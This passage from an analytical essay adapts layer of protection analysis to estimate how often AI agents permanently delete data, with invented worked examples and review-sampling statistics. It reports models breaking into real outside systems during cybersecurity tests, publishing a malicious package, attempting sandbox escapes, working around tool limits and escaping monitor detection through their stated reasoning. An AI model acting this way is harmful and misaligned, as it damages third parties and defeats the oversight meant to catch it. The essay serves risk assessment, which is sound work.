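The resulting risk scores are about 2.56 million for the robot and 0.97 million for the bank's agent, a ratio of 2.65. Almost all of that ratio comes from the values assigned to severity and potential to spread. Their product is 2.64 times as high for the robot, and the remaining differences nearly cancel out. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how bad the modellers judged a collision to be, and hardly at all on how often either system fails.

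Karim and colleagues varied the assumptions in 5,000 simulated runs, and 5% of the robot's scores were above 6.8 million. But the score is proportional to the frequency of the threat, so if their estimate of that frequency was ten times too low, the score should have been about 26 million. The simulated spread doesn't account for a starting value that is badly wrong. Their threat model also assumes an adversary, so the first term is an attack frequency, which many security analysts refuse to assign.

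The paper acknowledges that the framework's formula treats its first five terms as independent, and it recommends that future work replace the experts' values with measurements from systems in use. For LOPA, those measurements matter most. Without them, a company can use the framework to organise its assumptions about an agent, but not to find the number of attempts per year.

### A rough number or none

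A rough starting value is useful because a company has to choose its safeguards before it has any data. Even if the company doesn't state a number, its choices will imply one, since leaving out an approval check assumes that attempts are rare or do little harm. Others can challenge a written value, and the company can use it as the prior in a Bayesian update once it has logs. For nuclear plants, INL advises checking that the borrowed value is consistent with the plant's own data before combining them. If a borrowed rate implies 20 attempts in the first 10,000 sessions and careful reviewers find none, the company should drop the rate instead of averaging it with the new data.

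The argument against using such rates is that people keep using them without their caveats. Many of the rates that CEMHD5 published in 2017 date from the early 1980s, when its predecessor derived them for chlorine plants, and CEMHD5 asks users to treat them as a starting point. Its rate for the catastrophic failure of a double-walled tank of liquefied natural gas is once in 20 million tank-years. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that the rate is that low would take 60 million tank-years without a failure. The rate is a judgement, but it looks the same in a table as a measured rate.

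Experience in other industries doesn't show whether borrowed values tend to be too high or too low. Nuclear meltdowns have been hundreds of times more frequent than licensing studies calculated. Process Improvement Institute's *Estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site* describes an overestimate. If a chemical site has 1,000 accident scenarios and tolerates each of them once in 1,000 years, adding the rates gives one accident a year. The firm says that in its experience the rate is closer to one every 100 years, but it gives no data.

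Bridges and colleagues explain that most companies set their limits for tolerable risk at chemical plants by running LOPA or something similar on scenarios that experts already considered well protected. If the tables make every risk look ten times too high, the limits are also about ten times too high, and the errors partly cancel. They don't cancel if a company compares a guessed attempt rate for its agents with a limit from its chemical division.

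On balance, a rough value is worth having if the company writes it as a range and checks whether its decision holds at both ends. The range should be wide. Analysts usually allow a factor of ten either way for a LOPA value, but the published rates for a gasket span a factor of about 70 either side of their midpoint, and engineers understand gaskets much better than they understand AI agents.

Suppose a company guesses that its agents will make 10 attempts a year to delete live data, with a range from 0.1 to 1,000, and that it will accept at most one loss in ten years. If an approval check misses 1 attempt in 100, 10 attempts a year would cause 0.1 losses a year, which just meets the limit. But at the top of the range, the company would lose ten databases a year, so it can't rely on the guess and needs to measure the rate or add protection. If it adds a second safeguard that also fails 1 time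 in 100, independently of the first, even 1,000 attempts a year would cause only 0.1 losses, and the company could go ahead without a more precise estimate.

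## Conditions that turn an attempt into harm

Ten attempts a year to delete live data could mean ten lost databases or none, depending on the conditions when the agent issues the command. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the initiating event frequency by the probabilities of these conditions, so an optimistic estimate of one lowers the calculated risk as much as a good safeguard would.

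### Before and after the damage

AIChE distinguishes enabling conditions, which act before dangerous material is released, from conditional modifiers, which act after. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the release is the moment the damaging command takes effect.

| Circumstance | When it acts | What it changes | How a company can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live credentials within reach | Before | The command works on live data | Try the agent's access against the live system |
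| Open network access | Before | The agent can affect outside systems | Try to connect out from the agent's environment |
| Unattended session | Before | Nobody reviews the command | Count sessions with permission prompts off |
| No usable backup | After | The deletion is permanent | Restore copies regularly |
| Late discovery | After | Good copies expire before anyone needs them | Compare the time to notice with how long copies last |

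The calculation has to estimate the same outcome that the company's limit covers. A backup can prevent a permanent loss but not an unauthorised deletion, so it affects the calculation only if the limit is on permanent losses.

An agent can bring about some of these conditions itself. The agent at PocketOS, for example, searched for the token it used. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. An analyst therefore has to consider what the agent could reach if it looked, as well as what its user gave it.

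Access can also be wider than a task needs. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The command could cause harm because the agent had permission to delete things on the server.

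### Counting a safeguard once

In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the lack of human approval can be an enabling condition (the session is unattended), or human approval can be a protection layer (a reviewer may stop the command). Suppose agents make 20 attempts a year, a quarter of them in sessions with permission prompts off, and reviewers stop 13.6% of the rest. Five attempts are never reviewed, and reviewers approve about 13 of the other 15, so about 18 go through.

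An analyst who multiplies 20 attempts by 0.25 for unattended sessions and then by 0.864 for the failure of approval gets about four. This leaves out the 15 attempts in attended sessions and applies the 0.864 to unattended sessions, which have no reviewer. The analyst can instead calculate attended and unattended sessions separately and add the results, or use a single approval failure probability of 0.9 for all sessions.

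If a backup fails 1 time in 10, entering it as both a protection layer and a conditional modifier multiplies the estimate by 0.01 instead of 0.1. An analyst can also count the backup a third time through the severity rating. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* that a company's severity categories usually already include the effect of such factors. A company that rates the deletion of its database as "a day's outage" has assumed that the restore will work, so it can't also multiply by 0.1 for the backup.

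Bridges and colleagues list seven attributes of a protection layer, including independence from the cause, regular validation, protection against unauthorised changes and a formal process for approving changes. A backup in a separate account could qualify if the agent can't reach it and someone tests it every month by restoring it. If one request deletes both the data and its backup, as at PocketOS, the backup doesn't qualify as a layer and shouldn't count as a modifier either.

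### How often nobody reviews the command

Anthropic has published several figures on how often people let its agents run without approval, but they measure different things.

| What Anthropic measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Interactive Claude Code sessions that start with permission prompts off | 25% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with about 750 sessions | over 40% |
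| Active command-line users who have written a rule that lets some shell commands skip the prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who have ever turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Tool calls through the public API with no apparent human involvement | 27% |

The figures on auto-approval by experience and on API calls come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The others come from Anthropic's August report on auto mode. The shares of sessions are the most useful for a LOPA that starts from attempts per session. The 62% is a share of people, and someone who clicked "don't ask again" once may still approve every command individually in their other projects.

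Even the 25% figure probably underestimates the share of sessions where dangerous commands can run unreviewed, because it leaves out sessions that start with prompts on but have rules that let commands run without one. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any shell command.

Experienced users also affect the share of sessions more than the average across users, because they run more sessions. If a company has equal numbers of new and experienced users, who use full auto-approval in 20% and 40% of their sessions, the average user's rate is 30%. But if the experienced users run 38,000 of the company's 40,000 sessions, 39% of all sessions use full auto-approval.

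Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it next stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are watching the agent instead of approving each step. A user who is watching can stop an agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach, but watching offers little protection against one command that deletes a database in seconds. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).

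All these shares describe use before 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. A session in auto mode has a classifier but no person approving each command. An analyst who treats the classifier as a protection layer has to leave it out of the figure for unattended sessions.

### What a reviewer stops

An attended session is safer only if the person reviewing commands refuses the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused, even though they knew they were being evaluated.

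Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier and reported how often one caught what the other missed. Those figures are enough to complete the comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, testers refused six, or 5%. A person reviewing commands after the classifier would therefore catch a smaller share than the overall 13.6%, probably because commands that look harmless to a classifier often look harmless to people too. If the two failed independently, both would miss a command 9.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the data. The gap is small here only because the testers caught so few commands overall.

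Developers might be more careful with their own systems than paid testers were with someone else's, or less careful because they have already approved hundreds of harmless prompts. In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so people may give more thought to a whole plan than to a single command. A failure probability of 0.86 becomes 1 when rounded to a power of ten, and a company would need to test its own reviewers before claiming a lower one.

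Reviewers may also defer to the agent even when they think about a decision. In the randomised trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis involving choices with more than one reasonable answer. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. These choices were about analysis rather than deleting data, but a user who asks the agent whether a command is safe is in a similar position.

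### Backups that fail and damage nobody notices

A backup job can stop working without anyone noticing until the company needs the data. AIChE calls this an unrevealed failure. Suppose the job silently stops once every two years on average, and the company repairs it whenever a test restore fails. The backup is then broken about 2% of the time with monthly tests and about 21% of the time with yearly tests.

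A company's own tests are the best source for the failure rate of its restores, because that rate varies so much with how the company stores and tests its backups. Twelve successful monthly restores with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at most 1 in 10 takes about 30 successful restores with no failures, and 1 in 100 takes about 300. The tests also need to cover the ways an agent could do damage. If the agent's credentials can delete the backups, even 300 successful restores don't measure the company's ability to recover after the agent deletes them.

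A deletion can be permanent despite good backups if it is discovered too late. If a company keeps copies for 30 days and notices a deletion after 40, it can't recover the data, even if every test restore worked. The loss of a whole database seldom goes unnoticed that long, since customers complain within minutes, but the deletion or alteration of a few hundred rows might. The two cases need separate estimates of the chance of permanent loss, because a single average would be too high for a large deletion and too low for a small one.

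Discovery can take months. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during its cybersecurity tests, in incidents going as far back as April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything. A victim of an April intrusion that kept backups for only 30 days would have had none from before the intrusion by the time it was discovered.

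### A condition nobody knew about

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Because of this disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. It later found a seventh.

All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. One outside partner, Irregular, built them all. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

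| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Its target became unreachable. It tried repeatedly to abort the task, could not, and broke into unrelated systems |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
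| Internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In June, Anthropic and Irregular would both have put the probability of an open connection near zero, because neither knew about the fault. The true probability for these runs was 1, and one attempt to load a public website from the test machines would have shown that the connection was open.

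Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it investigated. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. In September it withdrew its confident claims about what Claude had believed, and found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

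In a LOPA, the July account would place nearly all of the problem in the enabling condition, while the September account would also place some in the initiating event. The September account is safer to plan with, because closing the connection would have prevented all seven break-ins, but the models would still have been ready to attack the next time someone left a connection open.

### Dividing by the wrong runs

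Anthropic's first search missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6 because the AI agent used for the search overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. A later sweep of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Counting all those extra transcripts makes the rate look far lower, but even the first search's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is misleading. The break-ins required more than a possible route to the internet. The connection had to be actually open, and usually the target also had to be one that Claude could not reach or identify in the way the exercise intended. Anthropic has not published how many runs combined these conditions, and the rate among those runs depends heavily on that number.

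| Share of the 141,006 runs with the dangerous combination | Break-ins per run with that combination |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 43% |

A company whose agents always have internet access and often get stuck needs a figure from the right-hand column. If it used 1 in 23,500, it would be assuming that the dangerous combination is as rare in its own work as it was in Anthropic's tests. The seven runs were also not all independent, because the four by Opus 4.7 came from a single flawed exercise.

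### Re-enacting the incidents

Anthropic simulated these conditions to learn how models behave under them. In the main scenario, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted area, and the model had access to a simulated internet. Anthropic counted how many runs out of 150 included at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. It also counted attempts to break out of a sandbox in a second set of scenarios, which covered ordinary software engineering, data work and system operations.

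| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The second column is more relevant to most companies, whose agents fix bugs rather than attack networks. Opus 4.7 did less severe harm than Mythos 5.1 in the first scenario but tried to escape its sandbox far more often in the second, so no single multiplier for "a newer model" fits both scenarios.

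These percentages assume that the dangerous conditions hold. If a company expected ten sessions a year in which a connection was open, authorisation was unclear and the agent could finish its task only by going outside its limits, a rate of 31% would give about three harmful sessions. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use, and says that the measured rates are probably too high because the model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour.

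In every run with severe harm, the model had said it believed the situation was fake in some way, and in a simulation that belief is correct. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were also less likely to act harmfully when they did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which had its own incident with Mythos 5, disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test. If recognising the test explains much of the improvement, the true rate for the newer models in a real system could be well above 31%.

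### When attempts happen where conditions are worst

Multiplying the number of attempts by the average share of sessions with a dangerous condition is correct only if attempts are no more common in those sessions than elsewhere. In general,

average of (*a* × *c*) = average of *a* × average of *c* + covariance of *a* and *c*

where *a* is the attempt rate in a session and *c* is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance is positive when attempts are concentrated in sessions with the condition. Suppose a company has two kinds of work. The shares of unreviewed sessions below are borrowed from Anthropic's API study, in which 13% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 33% on highly complex ones had no apparent human involvement. The other numbers are invented.

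| | Routine coding | Live operations | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per year | 190,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sessions with live credentials in reach | 5% | 90% | 9.25% |
| Sessions without human review | 13% | 33% | 14% |
| Unreviewed attempts with live credentials | 0.07 | 11.9 | 12 |

Multiplying the three figures in the last column (50 × 0.0925 × 0.14) gives 0.65 a year, which is about 18 times too low. Most of the error comes from the credentials, because agents in live operations have them and also make most of the attempts. Each further condition that is also worse in those sessions increases the error.

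The chance that someone is in the danger zone at a chemical plant can also depend on whether something has gone wrong. Bridges and colleagues describe an incident at a shift change, when operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from two shifts were all there trying to fix the fault. A layer of protection analysis (LOPA) based on how many people are usually there would have missed most of them. Similarly, an agent's difficult jobs may run overnight, so the agent is most likely to get stuck when its user is asleep.

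The conditions that turn an attempt into harm can also make a safeguard less effective. Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, which read finished runs, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The mistaken conclusion that accompanied the attack would therefore have delayed its discovery. An analyst who multiplied the probability of the attack by the probability that the monitor would miss it, as if the two were unrelated, would have understated the harm.

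Two conditions can also occur together less often than independence implies. For example, many users probably turn off permission prompts in disposable copies because nothing there matters. If 25% of a company's sessions have prompts off and 10% can reach live data, independence implies that both hold in 2.5% of sessions. The true share could be anywhere from zero, if users always turn prompts on when a session can reach live data, to 10%, if they never do. Without further data, the cautious estimate is the smaller of the two probabilities, 10%, rather than their product.

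The better solution is to measure the conditions at the attempts themselves. If reviewers find 20 attempts in a company's logs and the agent had access to live credentials in 15 of them, the estimate should use 75%, even if only 9% of all sessions had such access. The sample is small, with a 90% interval from about 54% to 90%, but even the lower end is six times the rate across all sessions. Splitting the work into separate scenarios, as in the table, also removes most of the dependence.

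### Time at risk

The most common enabling condition in chemical plants is the fraction of time in which a failure would be dangerous. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a reaction that takes eight hours and can run out of control during two of them if cooling fails. If the plant runs 500 batches a year, the dangerous phase covers 1,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 11%. If cooling fails 0.1 times a year, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011 runaway reactions a year.

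Bridges and colleagues label this way of calculating time at risk "DO NOT USE THIS EQUATION". The equation assumes that cooling fails only during the dangerous two hours. If cooling fails earlier and nobody notices, it is still broken when the dangerous phase begins. Every unnoticed failure then causes a runaway, so the frequency of runaways is 0.1 a year, nine times higher. AIChE's summary also allows time at risk to be used only if failures are obvious when they happen, or if the plant can reliably find and correct them before the dangerous phase.

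An agent's failed attempt can also stay in place and succeed later. Suppose a company loads live credentials for two hours a week, or 1.2% of the time, and its agents make 20 attempts a year. If each attempt is a single command that fails at once without the credentials, about 0.24 a year will succeed. But if ten of the 20 are cleanup jobs that an agent has scheduled to run every hour with the wrong address, each will fail quietly until the credentials are loaded and then delete the data. About ten attempts a year will then succeed, more than 40 times as many. The company could use 1.2% as its success rate only if it checked for waiting scripts and jobs before loading the credentials.

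A yearly average can also hide a short period of high risk, a problem AIChE covers in an appendix. Suppose a company moves its main database over one weekend each year, with a 5% chance that an agent destroys it. The average of 0.05 losses a year would meet a limit of one loss every ten years, but few managers would knowingly accept a 1 in 20 chance of losing the database that weekend.

### Whether to use these factors at all

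CCPS allows both kinds of factor but says analysts should use them only when they fit the company's risk limits. It adds that most scenarios have no enabling condition and that some companies require sources or calculations for each value. One reason it gives for not banning these factors is that assuming every flammable release ignites, though simple and cautious, can greatly overstate the risk and hide the difference between a release that will probably ignite and one that probably won't.

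When CCPS took up the idea of a guidance book around 2010, Bridges and Dowell argued that companies should drop the factors altogether, but the committee overruled them. Bridges then joined the writing team, mainly to add warnings about misuse. They object mainly that a company can test a shutdown valve and record the results, but it rarely tests an assumption about how often people are nearby and seldom notices when a change at the plant makes that assumption wrong. They have not found one client, among about 200, that truly manages such changes.

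Bridges and colleagues also report a review of about 200 scenarios at one large client. About 90% of the time, the client had misused the probability that a vessel ruptures and the probability that people are present. It had misused time at risk essentially every time. The client needed the factors to meet very strict limits, such as one death in 100,000 years for each scenario. The figures come from consultants who oppose the factors and judged the client by their own rules, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. They do show how an analyst who has to get below a limit can be tempted to misuse the factors. Bridges and colleagues would rather set a less strict limit and meet it with testable safeguards.

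The objection about testing is weaker for agents than for chemical plants, if somebody runs the tests. A script can try every hour to reach the live database with an agent's credentials, and a company can restore its backups every week, but nobody can release flammable vapour to see how often it ignites. Without such tests, an assumption about an agent's surroundings deserves no more trust than one about a plant. The open connection in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for months, even though two specialised companies had set up the environment.

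Any condition without a recent test should therefore get a value of 1. CCPS's point about hidden differences still holds, but a company can address it by analysing agents in isolated copies separately from agents with live access and using test results to show that the isolation works. For unattended sessions, 1 is the right value in most cases anyway, because the rounding rule that Bridges and colleagues use for people's presence turns any share above 0.3 into 1, and the share among experienced users is already higher than that. A share of 25% would round down to 0.1, but it would not have stayed accurate for long, because in June 2026 the share of users with rules that let shell commands skip the prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

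## A worked estimate for one company

Suppose a company runs 400,000 agent sessions a year and wants to estimate how often it will permanently lose stored data. The company and all its figures are invented. The initiating event is a command that would destroy stored data and that the user did not request. The company will accept at most one permanent loss in ten years.

### From sessions to losses

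The company's logs record how many sessions went to each of three kinds of work. Reviewers have estimated the chance of an attempt in each kind, a script has checked which sessions could reach production credentials, and one in ten test restores has failed.

| | Code editing | Maintenance | Infrastructure | All work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per year | 300,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
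| Chance of an attempt per session | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.00008 |
| Attempts per year | 3 | 9 | 20 | 32 |
| Sessions with production credentials in reach | 2% | 5% | 50% | 3.9% |
| Dangerous attempts per year | 0.06 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Chance of no usable backup | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Permanent losses per year | 0.006 | 0.045 | 1 | 1.05 |

Infrastructure work makes up 2.5% of the sessions but produces 20 of the 32 attempts and about 95% of the expected losses. The 10% for backups has to include cases in which the same command deletes the data and its copies.

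The estimate is about one permanent loss a year without protection layers such as approval checks. To meet its limit, the company needs layers that together stop at least nine in ten of the dangerous attempts.

An average of one loss a year still leaves a 35% chance of a year with none. A first year without a loss would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

### The same calculation with averages

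Using only the company-wide figures gives 32 × 0.039 × 0.1, or about 0.12 losses a year, less than an eighth of the earlier estimate. This is so close to the limit that a safeguard stopping one attempt in five would seem to be enough.

Both calculations use the same number of attempts and the same backup figure, so the whole gap comes from the credentials. The 3.9% is an average over all sessions, three-quarters of which are code editing, where credentials are in reach only 2% of the time. But most attempts happen in infrastructure sessions, where credentials are in reach half the time, so 10.5 of the 32 attempts, or 33%, could affect live data.

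Insurers face a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a basic formula for expected losses, severity × probability × usage, and warns that industry-wide loss tables would average over systems that fail in very different ways. If each permanent loss cost this company $200,000, the detailed calculation would give an expected cost of $210,000 a year, while using the averages would give about $25,000.

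### How the invented rates compare with real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions from public projects for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 11 of those episodes, the damage was hard to reverse. That is about one in 1,900 sessions, nearly seven times the invented company's average rate of one attempt in 12,500.

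The two rates measure different things. Some of the 11 episodes destroyed no data, such as one in which an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. A language model graded the severity and agreed with human experts only 64% of the time, so the count of 11 is uncertain. On the other hand, the count leaves out blocked attempts and any damage the developer didn't mention in the conversation. The comparison can't confirm the invented rates, but it gives no reason to think they are far too high.

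It also supports treating infrastructure separately. Only one of the 11 episodes mainly affected the code or the task at hand, while four affected the wider project and five affected systems outside it. Among all damaging episodes, 8% of those in command-line sessions affected systems outside the project, compared with 2% of those in code editors.

### A thousand clean sessions

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the infrastructure sessions and find no attempts. At the assumed rate of 0.002, they would find two on average, but none 14% of the time, so the result does not rule out that rate.

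Atwood (2014) describes several ways to handle data with no failures. An analyst can use an upper confidence limit or a Bayesian prior that assumes very little, such as the Jeffreys prior, which here amounts to adding half an attempt to the count. The analyst can also use evidence from similar equipment, or break the system into parts that have their own data, as in the table above. These methods give quite different results for the company.

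| Treatment of the 1,000 clean sessions | Chance of an attempt per infrastructure session | Permanent losses per year, all work |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit (rule of three) | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| Jeffreys prior, average | 0.0005 | 0.3 |
| Earlier estimate of 0.002, worth 500 sessions of evidence | 0.0007 | 0.4 |
| Earlier estimate of 0.002, worth 5,000 sessions of evidence | 0.0017 | 0.9 |

All four results are above the limit of 0.1 losses a year, so the company still needs a protection layer. But the true rate in infrastructure work could be close to zero, which would leave only the 0.05 losses a year from the other two kinds of work. Even if the rates for those two were certain, reviewers would need about 31,000 clean infrastructure sessions, or three years' worth, to show with 95% confidence that the total is below 0.1.

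The sessions should come from many projects. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions contained a misalignment when the previous session in the same project did, compared with 34% otherwise. A thousand clean sessions from a few well-organised projects would therefore be weaker evidence than assumed in the table.

If an agent needs several steps to do damage, what a clean record shows also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which testers start an agent ten times at each step and it fails every time. The paper calculates how many further tries the agent could have before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the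 agent keeps the steps it has completed. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests.

At the invented company, an agent might find an access token in one session and save it to a file that later sessions can read. Reviewers who assumed that each session starts fresh would therefore be too optimistic.

### Which inputs matter most

Bridges and colleagues usually allow for a LOPA input being off by a factor of ten either way. In the published data they cite, a spring-loaded relief valve fails to open 0.5% of the time on average, with a 90% range from 0.013% to 2.3%. The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

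| Input changed | Assumed value | Losses per year if ten times lower | Losses per year if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no usable backup | 10% | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| Chance of an attempt, infrastructure | 0.002 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Number of infrastructure sessions | 10,000 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Credentials in reach, infrastructure | 50% | 0.15 | 2.1 (at 100%) |
| Any one input for maintenance | | 1.0 | 1.5 |
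| Any one input for code editing | | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The backup figure comes first because it applies to all three kinds of work. The company can count its infrastructure sessions, so that row adds little uncertainty about last year, though it matters for planning. The credentials figure can at most double, but lowering it would greatly reduce expected losses. They would fall to 0.15 a year if the company removed production credentials from nine-tenths of the infrastructure sessions that have them.

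However, a factor of ten may be far too narrow for code editing. To support the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 sessions and find no harmful attempts. If they had read only 1,000 sessions of each kind and found none, all three rates could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

| | Attempts per year at a rate of 0.003 | With credentials in reach | Permanent losses per year |
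|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing | 900 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Maintenance | 270 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Infrastructure | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |

On that evidence, code editing could cause as many losses as infrastructure work. It ranks last in the sensitivity table only because the analyst assumed a very low rate for it, so the assumption needs a source.

Changing one input at a time also understates the total uncertainty. Suppose the backup figure and the infrastructure attempt rate each have a 90% range of a factor of ten either way, and their errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Their product then has a 90% range of about a factor of 26 either way. Measuring either one to within a factor of two reduces that to a factor of 11, and measuring both that well reduces it to less than 3.

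*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examined nine risk models with four factors each and similarly found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the total.

According to Bridges and colleagues, a LOPA result that uses any enabling conditions or conditional modifiers is not precise even to a power of ten. This calculation uses one of each, so the company should report "about one loss a year" rather than 1.05.

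### What to measure next

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends prioritizing the experiments that could most change the uncertainty about a risk. The resources required also matter, and in this estimate they differ greatly between inputs.

| Measurement | Example result | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test restores | 10 failures | 5.5% to 16% |
| 5,000 reviewed infrastructure sessions | 10 attempts | 0.0011 to 0.0034 per session |

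Each measurement estimates its input to within about a factor of two, so 100 restores are roughly as informative as 5,000 session reviews. The company should therefore test its backups first. It should spread the tests over different systems and weeks, because a broken backup job will fail every day until someone repairs it. It should also keep running the script that checks credentials, which takes almost no effort.

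The session reviews come next, and the choice of sessions makes a large difference. Reviewers who read 4,000 sessions chosen at random from all 400,000 should expect to find about 0.3 attempts. They would do better to read only sessions with production credentials in reach. These 15,500 sessions contain all the dangerous attempts, and reading them also avoids assuming that attempts are equally common with and without credentials.

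A fixed number of reviews gives the most precise estimate when each group's share is proportional to its number of sessions times the standard deviation of the outcome. For rare events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the rate. With the invented rates, the 4,000 reviews would cover 3,110 infrastructure sessions, 630 maintenance sessions and 260 code-editing sessions, and reviewers should find about six attempts.

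*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) notes that this ideal division is seldom practical, because it depends on quantities that nobody knows before the review. Its method gives each group reviews in proportion to its size and then, within each group, favours the cases that a score marks as likely errors. In a test on handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%, this cut the squared error of the estimate ninefold compared with random sampling. On another set of digits, it worked better to favour likely errors without grouping the cases.

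For this company, proportional shares would give infrastructure only about a third of the reviews, so even rough rates are a better guide to dividing them. A poor division makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, if the reviewers weight each finding by the session's chance of selection. These weights can be large. One attempt found among the 3,110 infrastructure sessions would add 0.16 losses a year to the estimate, while one found among the 260 code-editing sessions would add 2.3. At the assumed rate, the chance of finding an attempt in those 260 sessions is only about 1 in 400, so finding even one would be a strong reason to read more code-editing sessions.

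Reviewers may also want to check results as they go and stop once they have seen enough. This makes errors more likely with an ordinary confidence limit, because reviewers could stop when the data happened to look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a limit that remains valid no matter when reviewers stop. It bounds the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before, which matters here because agents can destroy data through commands that no reviewer thought to list.

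The method works like a series of bets that this chance is below some value *u*. In a simple version that makes the largest possible bets, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the stake by 1 + *u*, and each new kind of failure multiplies it by *u*. The reviewers can stop with 95% confidence once the stake has grown 20-fold. For *u* = 0.003, that takes about 1,000 sessions without a new kind of failure, which matches the rule of three. But one new kind of failure would cut the stake to 0.3% of its value, so the full method averages over smaller bets and later starting points.

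Li and colleagues tested it on real coding-agent sessions, whose failures fell into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. They also tried a cheaper labeller that made mistakes, and checked a random share of its labels. This reduced the verified labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943. The company could do the same if its agents produce far more sessions than its reviewers can read. Most of the failures in this test were much less serious than a deleted database, so a similar test for destructive commands alone would have fewer categories but a much stricter threshold.

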